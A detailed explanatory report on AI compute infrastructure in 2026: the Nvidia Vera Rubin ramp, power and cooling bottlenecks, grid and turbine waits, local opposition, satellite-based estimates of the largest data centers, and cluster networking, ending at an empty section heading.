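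Nvidia calls the Vera Rubin ramp the fastest product ramp in its history. That is true in dollars, since Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, compared with $11 billion for Blackwell. But it made up a smaller share of data center revenue, at 19% compared with Blackwell's 31%. The ramp was probably no faster in number of GPUs either, because each GPU sold for twice the price. The quarter's 3,300 racks were less than a month of production at the rate Nvidia's partners had reached with the GB300 a year earlier, so Blackwell still made up most of the GPUs Nvidia shipped that quarter.

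Supply is now the main limit on the ramp. *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* (Lee and Li, 2026) reported on 9 November that Vera Rubin faced supply constraints, and Nvidia said eight days later that demand still exceeded supply. Nvidia was adding suppliers of advanced packaging and of substrates, the bases on which packaged chips sit, and its purchase commitments had reached $390 billion, according to the partial transcript in 刘蕊's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). Nvidia says it charges all customers the same price and gives priority to those with the money and a data center ready to use the racks. This should leave fewer racks sitting in warehouses, but it also favours companies that have already secured power.

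TrendForce expects GB300 demand to stay strong through the first half of 2027 and Vera Rubin to become the largest product for the full year. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending January 2027, with Vera Rubin driving part of the growth.

### What a yearly cycle gains and costs

Nvidia plans to follow Vera Rubin with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation called Feynman in 2028. The case for such a fast cycle is that each new rack does more work for its price and power. For Vera Rubin, the gain depends heavily on the workload. In the November 2026 MLPerf results, Rubin trained models 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as the GB300. At twice the price, that means anywhere from 30% less training per dollar of hardware to about the same amount. In inference, vLLM measured up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput per GPU on one model, or up to 1.85 times as much per dollar. A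 company that mainly serves models has a good reason to upgrade, while one that mainly trains them would do about as well with GB300s if it could get them. Software tuning may improve Rubin's results in both training and inference.

The fast cycle also partly protects Nvidia against delays. Because two generations are on sale at once, Blackwell could fill the gap when Rubin looked likely to be late. In 2024, by contrast, Nvidia had only the much less capable Hopper to offer while it fixed Blackwell.

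One drawback is that Nvidia announces products before its plans for them are final. It unveiled Rubin CPX, a chip for reading long prompts, in September 2025 with three launch partners, and by March 2026 had dropped it from its presentations without comment. In August 2026 TrendForce reported that Rubin Ultra's memory and server design were still not final, although Nvidia plans to sell it in 2027. Data centers take longer than a year to plan and build, so developers have to choose power and cooling systems for racks whose requirements may change. Lockwood suspects that Nvidia scaled back the Rubin Ultra rack because it had not given hyperscalers enough time to prepare for the original 600-kilowatt design.

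Each change of generation also disrupts manufacturing, though less than it once did. Nvidia's gross margin was 71.3% in the quarter ended April 2025, excluding a charge for unsold chips, and rose to about 75% as GB200 and GB300 production matured. Nvidia expects it to fall to 71–72% in the quarter ending January 2027. The start of Vera Rubin production may explain some of the fall, but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, also cites rising costs, and memory has become much more expensive.

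For buyers, the largest risk is that their racks lose value quickly. Lockwood cites an analysis in which a GPU's computing time loses 70–80% of its value in two years, so a rack that waits six months for power could miss much of its most profitable period. In 2026, however, rental prices have risen. Nvidia reported in May that the cost of renting an H100 had risen 20% since January, and in November that some customers had renewed Hopper contracts at up to twice the original price. Nvidia sells these chips and probably chose the strongest examples, but its figures fit a market in which buyers cannot get enough new chips.

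Obsolescence will probably become a cost again when supply catches up with demand. Until then, even old racks earn money, and better software makes them more productive. Nvidia measured that software and other improvements raised the GB300's inference throughput by a factor of 2.7 in the six months before May 2026. Many workloads would gain less than that from a new generation of hardware.

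## Electric power and cooling

Buildings need enough power and cooling for racks that draw 150 to 225 kilowatts each, and arranging this often takes longer than making the racks. TrendForce's *Aggressive Procurement of NVIDIA GB and Rubin Racks by North American CSPs* (2026) estimates that the five largest North American cloud companies will add 18 gigawatts to their servers' power consumption in 2026, compared with 2.8 gigawatts in 2023.

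### From power plant to chip

A transformer next to the power plant raises the voltage to as much as several hundred thousand volts to reduce losses in the lines. At the data center, a substation lowers the voltage. Switchgear, a set of switches and circuit breakers, then divides the power between buildings and cuts off faulty circuits. If the grid fails, batteries supply power until backup generators start. Power supplies in the rack turn the alternating current into direct current at about 50 volts, and converters on the boards lower that to about one volt for the chips.

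Developers in the United States face these waits:

| Step | Wait | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection for a new data center | Over 5 years in the worst cases | June 2026 |
| Large gas turbine | About 5 years | July 2026 |
| Transformer at the power plant | 144 weeks on average | Mid-2025 |
| Large substation transformer | 128 weeks on average, 4–5 years at the highest voltages | Mid-2025 |
| Construction | 12–18 months | 2026 |
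| Installing and testing racks | 1–2 months | 2026 |

The waits overlap if a developer orders everything at the start, so the longest one usually decides when the site opens.

**Connection approvals.** According to TrendForce, most US power markets can generate enough electricity for the data centers already approved, and the main bottleneck is transmission. TrendForce's five-year figure is for PJM, the largest US grid operator, whose territory includes Virginia. Speculative requests lengthen the queues for grid connections. According to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026), the Texas grid operator was assessing over 410 gigawatts of requests from large users in April 2026, nearly five times the state's record demand. Data centers made up 87% of the total, but the study classes 311 gigawatts of their requests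 as "phantom" demand, which would leave about 45 gigawatts of serious ones. Speculative filings slowed after Texas began to require proof of control over the land and a study fee of at least $100,000.

**Gas turbines.** GE Vernova's backlog grew from 100 to 116 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026, and the company was already taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). The backlog equals almost five years of production at the 24 gigawatts a year that the company plans to reach by 2028. Mitsubishi Power said delivery times across the industry were five years, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). S&P Global also reported that Siemens Energy still had slots for 2029 and 2030, but that they were filling quickly.

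**Transformers.** The averages in the table come from a Wood Mackenzie survey reported by Power Magazine, which also reported that power transformer prices had risen 77% since 2019. In May 2026, pv magazine (2026) cited waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives shorter waits, over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 for the largest, but its figures are not limited to the United States. The United States imported an estimated 80% of its power transformers in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie. Rystad expects new factories to add nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of yearly output in 2026, which could in principle handle about 200 gigawatts. Because electricity passes through several transformers on its way to a rack, the added output will support less new demand than that.

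**Skilled labor.** Killian (2026) warned in June in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* that a shortage of skilled workers could slow construction even where developers have the money. Much of the difficult work comes after the shell is built. At a New Jersey site for the neocloud Nebius, the developer planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. The shell went up quickly, but late equipment and the installation of electrical and cooling systems extended the job to 10 or 11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast.

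### What one gigawatt can run

A site with 1 gigawatt of facility power that uses 1.2 units of it for each unit of IT power can supply:

IT power: 1,000 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 833 megawatts

GB300 racks at 150 kilowatts: 833 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5,500

GPUs: 5,500 × 72 ≈ 400,000

This assigns all the IT power to the racks, but storage, management machines and the switches between racks also need some. Dividing the IT power by Epoch AI's ratio of 1.14 to allow for them leaves about 731 megawatts for the racks.

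| | GB300 at 150 kW | VR200 at 225 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Racks, if they use all the IT power | 5,500 | 3,700 |
| GPUs | 400,000 | 267,000 |
| Racks, after network and storage | 4,900 | 3,250 |
| GPUs | 350,000 | 234,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 0.9 million | 2.1 million |

A less efficient site, with 1.4 units of facility power per unit of IT power, could run only about 300,000 GB300 GPUs.

The Vera Rubin site has more than twice the peak 8-bit speed of the GB300 site, with a third fewer GPUs. Judging by the MLPerf results, however, it would train models between 7% slower and about 30% faster. A company short of power therefore gains much more from Vera Rubin if it mainly runs models rather than trains them.

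### Liquid cooling

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. To carry away 150 kilowatts with air that warms by 15°C, fans would have to push about 8 cubic metres of air through the rack every second. Water that warms by the same amount would have to flow at 2.4 litres per second. Air cooling also needs tall heat sinks and wide gaps, which would spread the GPUs out and lengthen the copper links between them. TrendForce reports that the newest racks from Nvidia and AMD, and those with the cloud companies' own chips, use liquid cooling, which makes each server thinner and lets more chips fit in a rack.

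A building with liquid-cooled racks needs pumps, heat exchangers and a second set of pipes. Clean coolant circulates through the racks and passes its heat to a separate water loop, which carries the heat to equipment outside. A hall for GB300s also needs air cooling for the heat that the liquid does not remove, up to 22 kilowatts per rack. Operators cannot easily convert an older hall that has none of this plumbing.

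The amount of water that liquid cooling uses depends on how the site releases heat outdoors, because the loop inside the building is closed and needs little water after the first fill. A cooling tower evaporates about 1.5 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour of heat. If the one-gigawatt site ran at full load and used only cooling towers, it would evaporate about 30 million litres a day. Dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator, evaporate no water but need more fans and work less well in hot weather. They suit liquid-cooled racks because the coolant can be warmer than the air that older servers need, so outdoor air can cool it for more of the year.

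### Why training makes demand swing

In a large training run, all the GPUs calculate at the same time and then exchange results. Their power use falls while they wait for data and jumps when they resume calculating. It can also drop suddenly when the run saves its progress or fails. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports swings of tens of megawatts from a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs. In GB300 racks, 100,000 GPUs would draw about 208 megawatts, so if each rack's power fell by half during an exchange, demand would drop by about 100 megawatts in a fraction of a second.

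Power plants cannot change their output as fast as AI training changes its demand for electricity, so the swings in demand disturb the grid's voltage and frequency. The problem is worse for a site that runs on its own generators, because it has no larger grid to absorb the changes. Capacitors in the GB300's power supplies smooth demand by storing energy when demand is low and releasing it when demand jumps. Batteries do the same over longer periods. Software can also limit how fast the GPUs speed up, or give them dummy calculations during pauses, though the dummy calculations waste electricity. Inference causes fewer sharp swings because users' requests arrive at different times.

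### What 800 volts is for

An 800-volt supply reduces the current into the rack, just as Vera Rubin's 50-volt supply does on its boards. At 50 volts, a 225-kilowatt Vera Rubin rack needs 4,500 amps. TrendForce expects a Rubin Ultra rack to draw about 660 kilowatts:

At 50 volts: 660,000 ÷ 50 = 13,200 amps

At 800 volts: 660,000 ÷ 800 = 825 amps

Carrying 13,200 amps would take very thick copper bars. Raising the voltage to 800 volts of direct current avoids this. A separate power rack converts the alternating current to direct current, which leaves more room for chips.

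In June 2026, TrendForce expected Nvidia's 800-volt power rack to be ready to ship in the third quarter. The rack would be optional for Vera Rubin, which can still run on ordinary power supplies. TrendForce expected more customers to adopt it after Rubin Ultra's launch in the second half of 2027, with widespread use in 2028. Each power rack would supply one or two Rubin Ultra racks. This schedule could slip because Rubin Ultra's design was still not final in August, and a smaller Rubin Ultra rack would make the switch to 800 volts less urgent.

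### Getting around the grid

A site that generates its own electricity can open before its grid connection is ready, or operate without one. Sites that plan to generate some or all of their own power make up less than 10% of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity, according to figures from the energy data firm Currence reported in Patrizio (2026), *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*.

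Many developers chose small gas turbines based on jet engines. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) reports that small turbines take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 months for larger combined-cycle plants, which also use exhaust heat to make steam and generate more electricity. In a handful of US government examples, the jet-engine type cost over 50% more. Tom's Hardware's *Turbine shortage threatens AI datacenters as wait times stretch into 2030* reports that manufacturers were scheduling many new orders for 2028 to 2030, so buyers without a reservation may have lost most of the time advantage. Elon Musk's xAI rented turbines, installed some before it had permits and imported a dismantled power plant.

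Gas engines, which burn fuel in cylinders, come in smaller units, so a developer can add them gradually and repair one while the rest keep running. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction and emit much less pollution, but they still need a gas supply.

A campus that Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, had problems with both permits and gas. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced its delays through public filings. A plant that could emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source of pollution and faces a stricter review. The applicant divided the gas turbines into two plants and requested limits of 248.9 and 249.97 tons. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and later postponed their decision after receiving about 7,155 public comments. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications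 and chose Bloom Energy fuel cells, which were expected to emit about 37 tons.

The fuel cells needed a new pipeline to carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, enough to generate about 2.4 gigawatts of electricity at 50% efficiency. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review instead of using the fast-track process. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. In June Oracle was still promising delivery to its customer in the first half of 2027.

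Solar power can avoid the need for gas but takes up a lot of land. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of solar panels covers about 30 square kilometres and supports about a fifth of a gigawatt of data center capacity. A one-gigawatt data center would therefore need about 150 square kilometres of panels, plus batteries or gas for the night. According to one proposal, a large off-grid solar site would take about two years to build, but as of December 2025 Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center that would run mainly on solar power.

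Operators can also agree to use less electricity when the grid is busiest. Grid companies build for a few hours of extreme demand, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Epoch AI cites a study that found the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new data centers if those data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%. That equals 22 hours at full power, which the study spreads over 85 hours, so each site would cut its demand by about a quarter during those hours. Batteries could cover part of the cut, and the operator could slow or pause training for the rest. Google has agreed to such arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee. Epoch AI warns that the 76-gigawatt figure may be optimistic because nobody has tried this at close to that scale. Technology companies have also objected to a PJM proposal that could have made such cuts mandatory.

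### Local opposition

Digital Gateway, a large project that the developer QTS had planned in Virginia, was cancelled. Hsiao (2026), in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, sees the cancellation as a sign that land, power and community support may now matter as much as chips. Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed moratoriums on new data centers.

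Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that this opposition has barely affected capacity due in 2026. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, but the state had less than 5 megawatts of planned data centers. At least four Indiana counties enacted moratoriums, but none had any data centers. For most of the projects that opponents stopped elsewhere, developers had not ordered equipment or secured a grid connection. The New Mexico campus is an exception, since Oracle had the money and a customer.

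Opponents of data centers have since had much more success at the polls. In November 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). These votes will probably have little effect in 2027, because most sites due that year are already under construction. They could matter more later in the decade, because a data center can take over four years from land purchase to delivery, and developers are now choosing sites for 2030 from fewer places.

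### Power or chips

In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the data center projects due that year could face delays, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. In July Currence published an almost identical estimate of 16 gigawatts due in 2026, with about 5 under construction and 11 not yet started. The figures are so similar that they probably come from the same data, so the second estimate adds little support to the first.

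Knuhtsen and colleagues reject this estimate. From satellite images, they count more than 5 gigawatts under construction by the two largest hyperscalers alone, and they say that many of the missing projects were announcements with no realistic chance of opening in 2026. Their 2026 forecast for the sites that North American hyperscalers build themselves changed by only about 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis sells this data and has an interest in discrediting rivals, but TrendForce's estimate supports their view, because five cloud companies could not have powered anything like 18 gigawatts of new servers if the whole industry had opened only 5 gigawatts of sites.

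Some chips have certainly sat unused for lack of power, including the Microsoft stock that TechRadar described and the Nvidia servers reportedly in storage at Amazon. Amazon's idle stock, about 1,250 to 1,700 racks, would need roughly 190 to 250 megawatts to run. Leaving that stock idle is a serious waste for Amazon, but it equals only about a week of worldwide production.

Microsoft partly caused its own shortage of powered buildings. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* found that the company had deliberately stopped work on several large campuses that already had energy and all their approvals, which reduced its capacity for 2025 and 2026. The freeze was a business decision, so it is weak evidence of a chip shortage. Core Scientific, a data center developer in Texas, is a clearer case of chips delaying a site, because it had to redesign part of its Denton campus after Nvidia changed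 the GB200.

The best evidence that chips are a tighter limit than power comes from chip suppliers. Wafers and memory were sold out in 2026 while prices rose, which is hard to explain if most buyers had nowhere to install more chips. Chiam and colleagues argued in March that hyperscalers would have spent even more if they could have bought the chips. They also found every neocloud's small clusters fully booked, but this is weaker evidence, since a shortage of data centers with power would have the same effect. Nvidia also favours customers with a data center ready, which hides some of the power shortage because companies without one may never get to place an order.

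CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from a Washington think tank, makes the case for power as a ceiling, arguing that the availability of energy now matters more to AI than peak chip performance. Epoch AI disagrees. It attributes the long stagnation of US power supply to flat demand, since real electricity prices hardly changed in 20 years, and expects shortages to add months rather than years to construction. Chips cost about ten times as much as power in a frontier data center, so if electricity prices tripled, the two together would cost only about 18% more:

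(10 + 3) ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 1.18

The cost argument is strong, but the expected delay now looks too short for some sites. GE Vernova's turbine backlog ran into 2028 when Epoch AI wrote in December 2025, and by July 2026 the company was taking orders for 2031. An AI company can pay to get ahead of other turbine buyers, but spending more could not get Oracle's pipeline approved. The industry is less exposed to delays than any single project because it has hundreds of sites under way and can install its chips at whichever ones open first.

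Whether power or chips are scarcer in 2027 depends on how many of those sites open. SemiAnalysis's *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts more than 50 gigawatts of new data centers worldwide that year, while the investor Brad Gerstner guessed about 25. Gerstner's number is probably too low, because SemiAnalysis counts over 24 gigawatts at 40 campuses alone, most of them more than half built. If each gigawatt supports 3,250 to 4,900 racks and a third of the space goes to other companies' chips and ordinary servers, 25 gigawatts would hold about 54,000 to 82,000 Nvidia racks, and 50 gigawatts twice as many. TrendForce's forecasts imply that Nvidia's partners will build roughly 85,000 to 140,000 racks in 2027. Power would therefore be the tighter limit if Gerstner is right. If SemiAnalysis is right, there would be space for nearly every rack, and some powered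 halls might be short of chips.

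## The largest data centers and the networks that join their chips

The largest AI data centers each hold hundreds of thousands of chips, but their owners rarely publish exact numbers. Outside researchers estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment, its permits and whatever the companies disclose.

### Measuring a site from outside

Cooling equipment is the most useful visible clue, because the heat it can remove shows roughly how much electricity the computers can use. Most modern AI sites have their fans and chillers on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI also looks for rows of backup generators and a substation, which help tell a data center from a warehouse. After reading that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county for cleared land and recognized buildings like the ones Amazon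 had built in Indiana.

Epoch AI estimates how much heat each cooling unit can remove from its type, its size and its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. The site's IT power is then:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. That flow would remove 212 megawatts of heat under the industry's usual conversion of 4,396 watts for every 3 gallons per minute.

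Air quality permits list the diesel generators at a site. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak power, but at the largest sites it is increasingly lower. Company statements are the best evidence when they include a number of chips. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing describes the first cluster at Colossus 2, in Memphis, as about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to mean the power of the servers alone, so the site's figures are:

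IT power: 210 × 1.14 ≈ 239 megawatts

Computing power: 110,000 × 2.53 ≈ 278,000 H100e

For most sites the chips are unknown, and Epoch AI infers them from the owner's recent purchases.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model gave results between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data, so errors at new sites may be larger. Epoch AI once estimated Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

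Buildings can also look finished long before they open. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at about 760,000 H100e as of late May, but Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now gives 419,000 for the same month. Meta uses large tents as data halls at the site, and infrared drone video from the end of August showed heat coming from only four of the six tents in one group.

Independent checks are scarce. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle site to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis does not publish its model. Epoch AI publishes its methods, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says the methods do not explain in detail how to read the satellite images.

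### The largest sites in December 2026

Epoch AI gives these estimates for sites in operation in early December 2026:

| Site | Chip owner | Users | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | B200, B300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | B200, B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818,000 |
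| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | B300 | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | B200 | 636 | 769,000 |

Colossus 2 now leads in both power and computing power. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked it behind New Carlisle in power. New Carlisle has 0.79 H100e per kilowatt, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 at the four Nvidia sites, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips are less efficient. The largest sites are all in the United States, and Huawei's Horinger site in China had 7% of Colossus 2's computing power in November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

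The order below first place is uncertain. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the last two to 1 November by comparing their progress with that of earlier buildings. Without them, Abilene would have 764,000 H100e and drop to fifth place. Prometheus's total is even less certain, because about 30% of it depends on gas plants having started up by the end of November, as planned. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* also relies on a rule of thumb for that site's last two buildings, which it assumes opened in October. The evidence for the earlier buildings is better, since the head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running there.

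### Announced and actual opening dates

Companies have mostly opened the first part of a site on time and finished the rest late. The dates in the table's last column are Epoch AI's estimates or are derived from them.

| Site and milestone | Announced for | Reached or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta, first buildings | November 2025 | October 2025 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first phase | Early 2026 | April 2026 |
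| Abilene, all eight buildings | Mid-2026 | November 2026 |
| Colossus 2, 1 gigawatt | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Prometheus, 1 gigawatt | 2026 | July 2027 |

On 12 November 2025, Microsoft announced the opening of its Atlanta data center, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings Atlanta-based AI ‘super factory’ online* (2025). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the first two buildings had been running for about a month by then. The date for Wisconsin comes from 3DTested's *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center*.

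The gigawatt dates for Colossus 2 and Prometheus are based on facility power, which favours the companies. By IT power, Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt only in November 2026 or shortly after, and Epoch AI does not expect Prometheus to do so until July 2028. When Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*). Meta planned to bring Prometheus online in 2026 as a one-gigawatt cluster (Particle.news, *Meta Unveils Hyperion and Prometheus to Build Multi-Gigawatt AI Clusters*).

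The plan for Abilene also shows how easily chips can be counted twice by mistake. According to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, the finished site would have 400,000 GB200 boards, or 800,000 GPUs. But at about 2,100 watts of IT power per GPU, 824 megawatts can support only about 390,000 GPUs, so the plan was almost certainly for 400,000 GPUs.

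Even the late sites were built quickly. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, began clearing land next to an existing building at Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had the site's first cluster running by October. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that the company finished a later building there in about five months and projects that the next will take about four.

### A record that doubles every seven months

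In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single site had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. It fitted an exponential curve to the ten sites or expansions that had set a new record. To allow for errors in their sizes and dates, it repeated the fit 1,000 times with both varied at random. Most of the results were between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, so the doubling time is uncertain.

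Later data support the estimate. Prometheus set two of the ten records, but with its corrected figures it never held first place. The trend does not depend on it, though. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had 1,475,000 about 2.25 years later:

14.75^(1 ÷ 2.25) ≈ 3.3 times a year

Progress has also been steadier than Epoch AI expected. In June, when Colossus 2 was about to reach 1.1 million H100e, Epoch AI predicted that no site would be much larger than that until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 has since grown by a third. Some other projects have fallen behind. Epoch AI had expected one of them, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to open in mid-November with almost a million H100e, but it was not among the five largest sites in December.

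The record for IT power doubled more slowly, every ten months, which means it grew by a factor of 2.3 a year. Computing power per watt at the largest sites therefore grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and most of the growth in computing power came from using more electricity.

### The earlier trend, from 2019 to 2025

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published by Pilz and colleagues in April 2025, is the main study of earlier growth. They searched the web, company announcements and existing lists of supercomputers, and compiled data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. To measure how the leading systems grew, they used the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

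| | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing performance (16-bit) | 2.5x |
| Number of chips | 1.6x |
| Performance per chip | 1.6x |
| Hardware cost | 1.9x |
| Power | 2.0x |
| Performance per watt | 1.34x |

The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus 1, with 200,000 chips, about 300 megawatts of power and $7 billion of hardware. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The dataset covers only about 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage of Google's chips is especially poor. These gaps affect the growth estimates less for the largest systems, which are harder to hide, but the dataset still includes only about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to 2030.

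Their growth rate of 2.5 times a year is lower than Epoch AI's 3.3 for several reasons. Most of their data comes from a time when few data centers from the investment boom that followed ChatGPT were finished. They also included government machines, whose performance grew only 1.9 times a year, compared with 2.7 for companies' systems. Epoch AI counts all the AI chips at a site, even if they do not work as one computer. The difference between 16-bit and 8-bit ratings explains little of the gap since 2024, because the H100 and Blackwell are both twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic.

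Comparing only the record holders strengthens the case for a real acceleration. Colossus 1 was just over 50 times as fast as Summit, the US government machine that led in January 2019, so growth between the two averaged only 1.9 times a year. Summit was unusually large for its time, so this figure probably understates the earlier trend.

### How the scale-out network connects racks

Data leaving a rack first passes through a network card. A cable connects the card to a "leaf" switch, which forwards the data to other GPUs on the same switch or to a second layer of "spine" switches. Larger clusters add a third layer to connect groups of spine switches.

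The number of ports on each switch limits the size of the network. In a network with full bandwidth, a leaf switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for the layer above. For switches with *k* ports, the largest possible networks are:

Two layers: *k*² ÷ 2

Three layers: *k*³ ÷ 4

Two layers of 128-port switches can connect 8,192 GPUs, and three layers can connect about 524,000. Each extra layer adds switches, cables and delay. Full bandwidth requires one link per GPU at every layer, so a three-layer cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs about 300,000 links. Operators can save money by giving the upper layers less bandwidth. Meta gave the top layer of its 24,000-GPU Llama 3 clusters a seventh of full bandwidth and used software to keep most traffic within groups of 3,072 GPUs.

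Dividing each GPU's connection among several parallel networks also reduces the number of switch layers needed. A switch with 128 ports at 400 gigabits per second can instead run as 512 ports at 100 gigabits per second, which lets two layers connect 131,072 GPUs. Microsoft's Fairwater sites have a single flat network designed for hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to Converge Digest's *Microsoft details network, silicon and data center architecture*. Microsoft also put the Atlanta racks on two floors to shorten the distances between them.

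At these speeds, ordinary copper cables work only over a few metres, so most links between racks are optical. A transceiver at one end turns electrical signals into pulses of laser light, and another at the far end turns them back. Fairwater Wisconsin has about 180,000 kilometres of fiber, enough to circle the Earth 4.5 times. Transceivers use power and fail fairly often. Some newer switches reduce the power needed by building the optical parts into the same package as the switch chip.

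Operators choose between InfiniBand and Ethernet for these links. InfiniBand came from supercomputing, and Nvidia is its main supplier. An InfiniBand sender transmits only when the receiver has room for the data, so the network does not lose data to congestion. Ordinary Ethernet switches discard data when they are overloaded, which can stall a training run while the sender resends it. AI clusters that use Ethernet therefore run a version called RoCE, which writes data directly into another machine's memory and slows senders down before the switches overflow. Ethernet has more suppliers and usually costs less, but it takes more tuning.

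In late 2023, Meta built two clusters of 24,000 H100s each, one with InfiniBand and one with RoCE, which runs over Ethernet, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. Meta reported that the two performed equally well after tuning, and it trained its largest Llama 3 model on the Ethernet cluster. The choice between them now probably depends more on price and supply than on speed.

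### Why larger clusters waste more of their computing power

Training usually divides each batch of text among many copies of the model. After every step, the copies have to average their proposed changes to the parameters. Suppose each GB200 rack holds one copy of a dense model with 400 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the changes take up 800 gigabytes, or about 11 gigabytes for each of the 72 GPUs. In a standard averaging method, each GPU sends about twice its share through its network card:

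Exchange: 2 × 11 ÷ 50 gigabytes per second ≈ 0.44 seconds

This time hardly depends on the number of racks, but the time for the calculation does. A batch of 32 million tokens takes about 6 × 400 × 10^9 × 32 × 10^6 ≈ 7.7 × 10^19 operations. If GPUs achieve 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, the calculation takes:

With 10,000 GPUs: 3.8 seconds

With 100,000 GPUs: 0.38 seconds

In the smaller cluster, most of the exchange can happen while the GPUs are still calculating. In the larger one, the exchange takes longer than the calculation, so the GPUs have to wait. The lab can use larger batches, but beyond some size the model learns less from each extra token. Meta saw a mild form of this problem with Llama 3, when utilization fell from 43% on 8,192 GPUs to 41% on 16,384. A single slow chip or bad link can also hold up every other GPU, because all of them must finish before the next step begins.

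Larger clusters also lose a larger share of their time to failures. If GPUs fail at the rate of Meta's H100s and each interruption takes up ten minutes in restarting and repeated work, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs loses about 5% of its time and one of 100,000 GPUs loses 25%. Labs can recover faster by keeping recent copies of the model in the memory of other machines. With a recovery time of one minute, the larger cluster would lose about 3%.

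### Training across several sites

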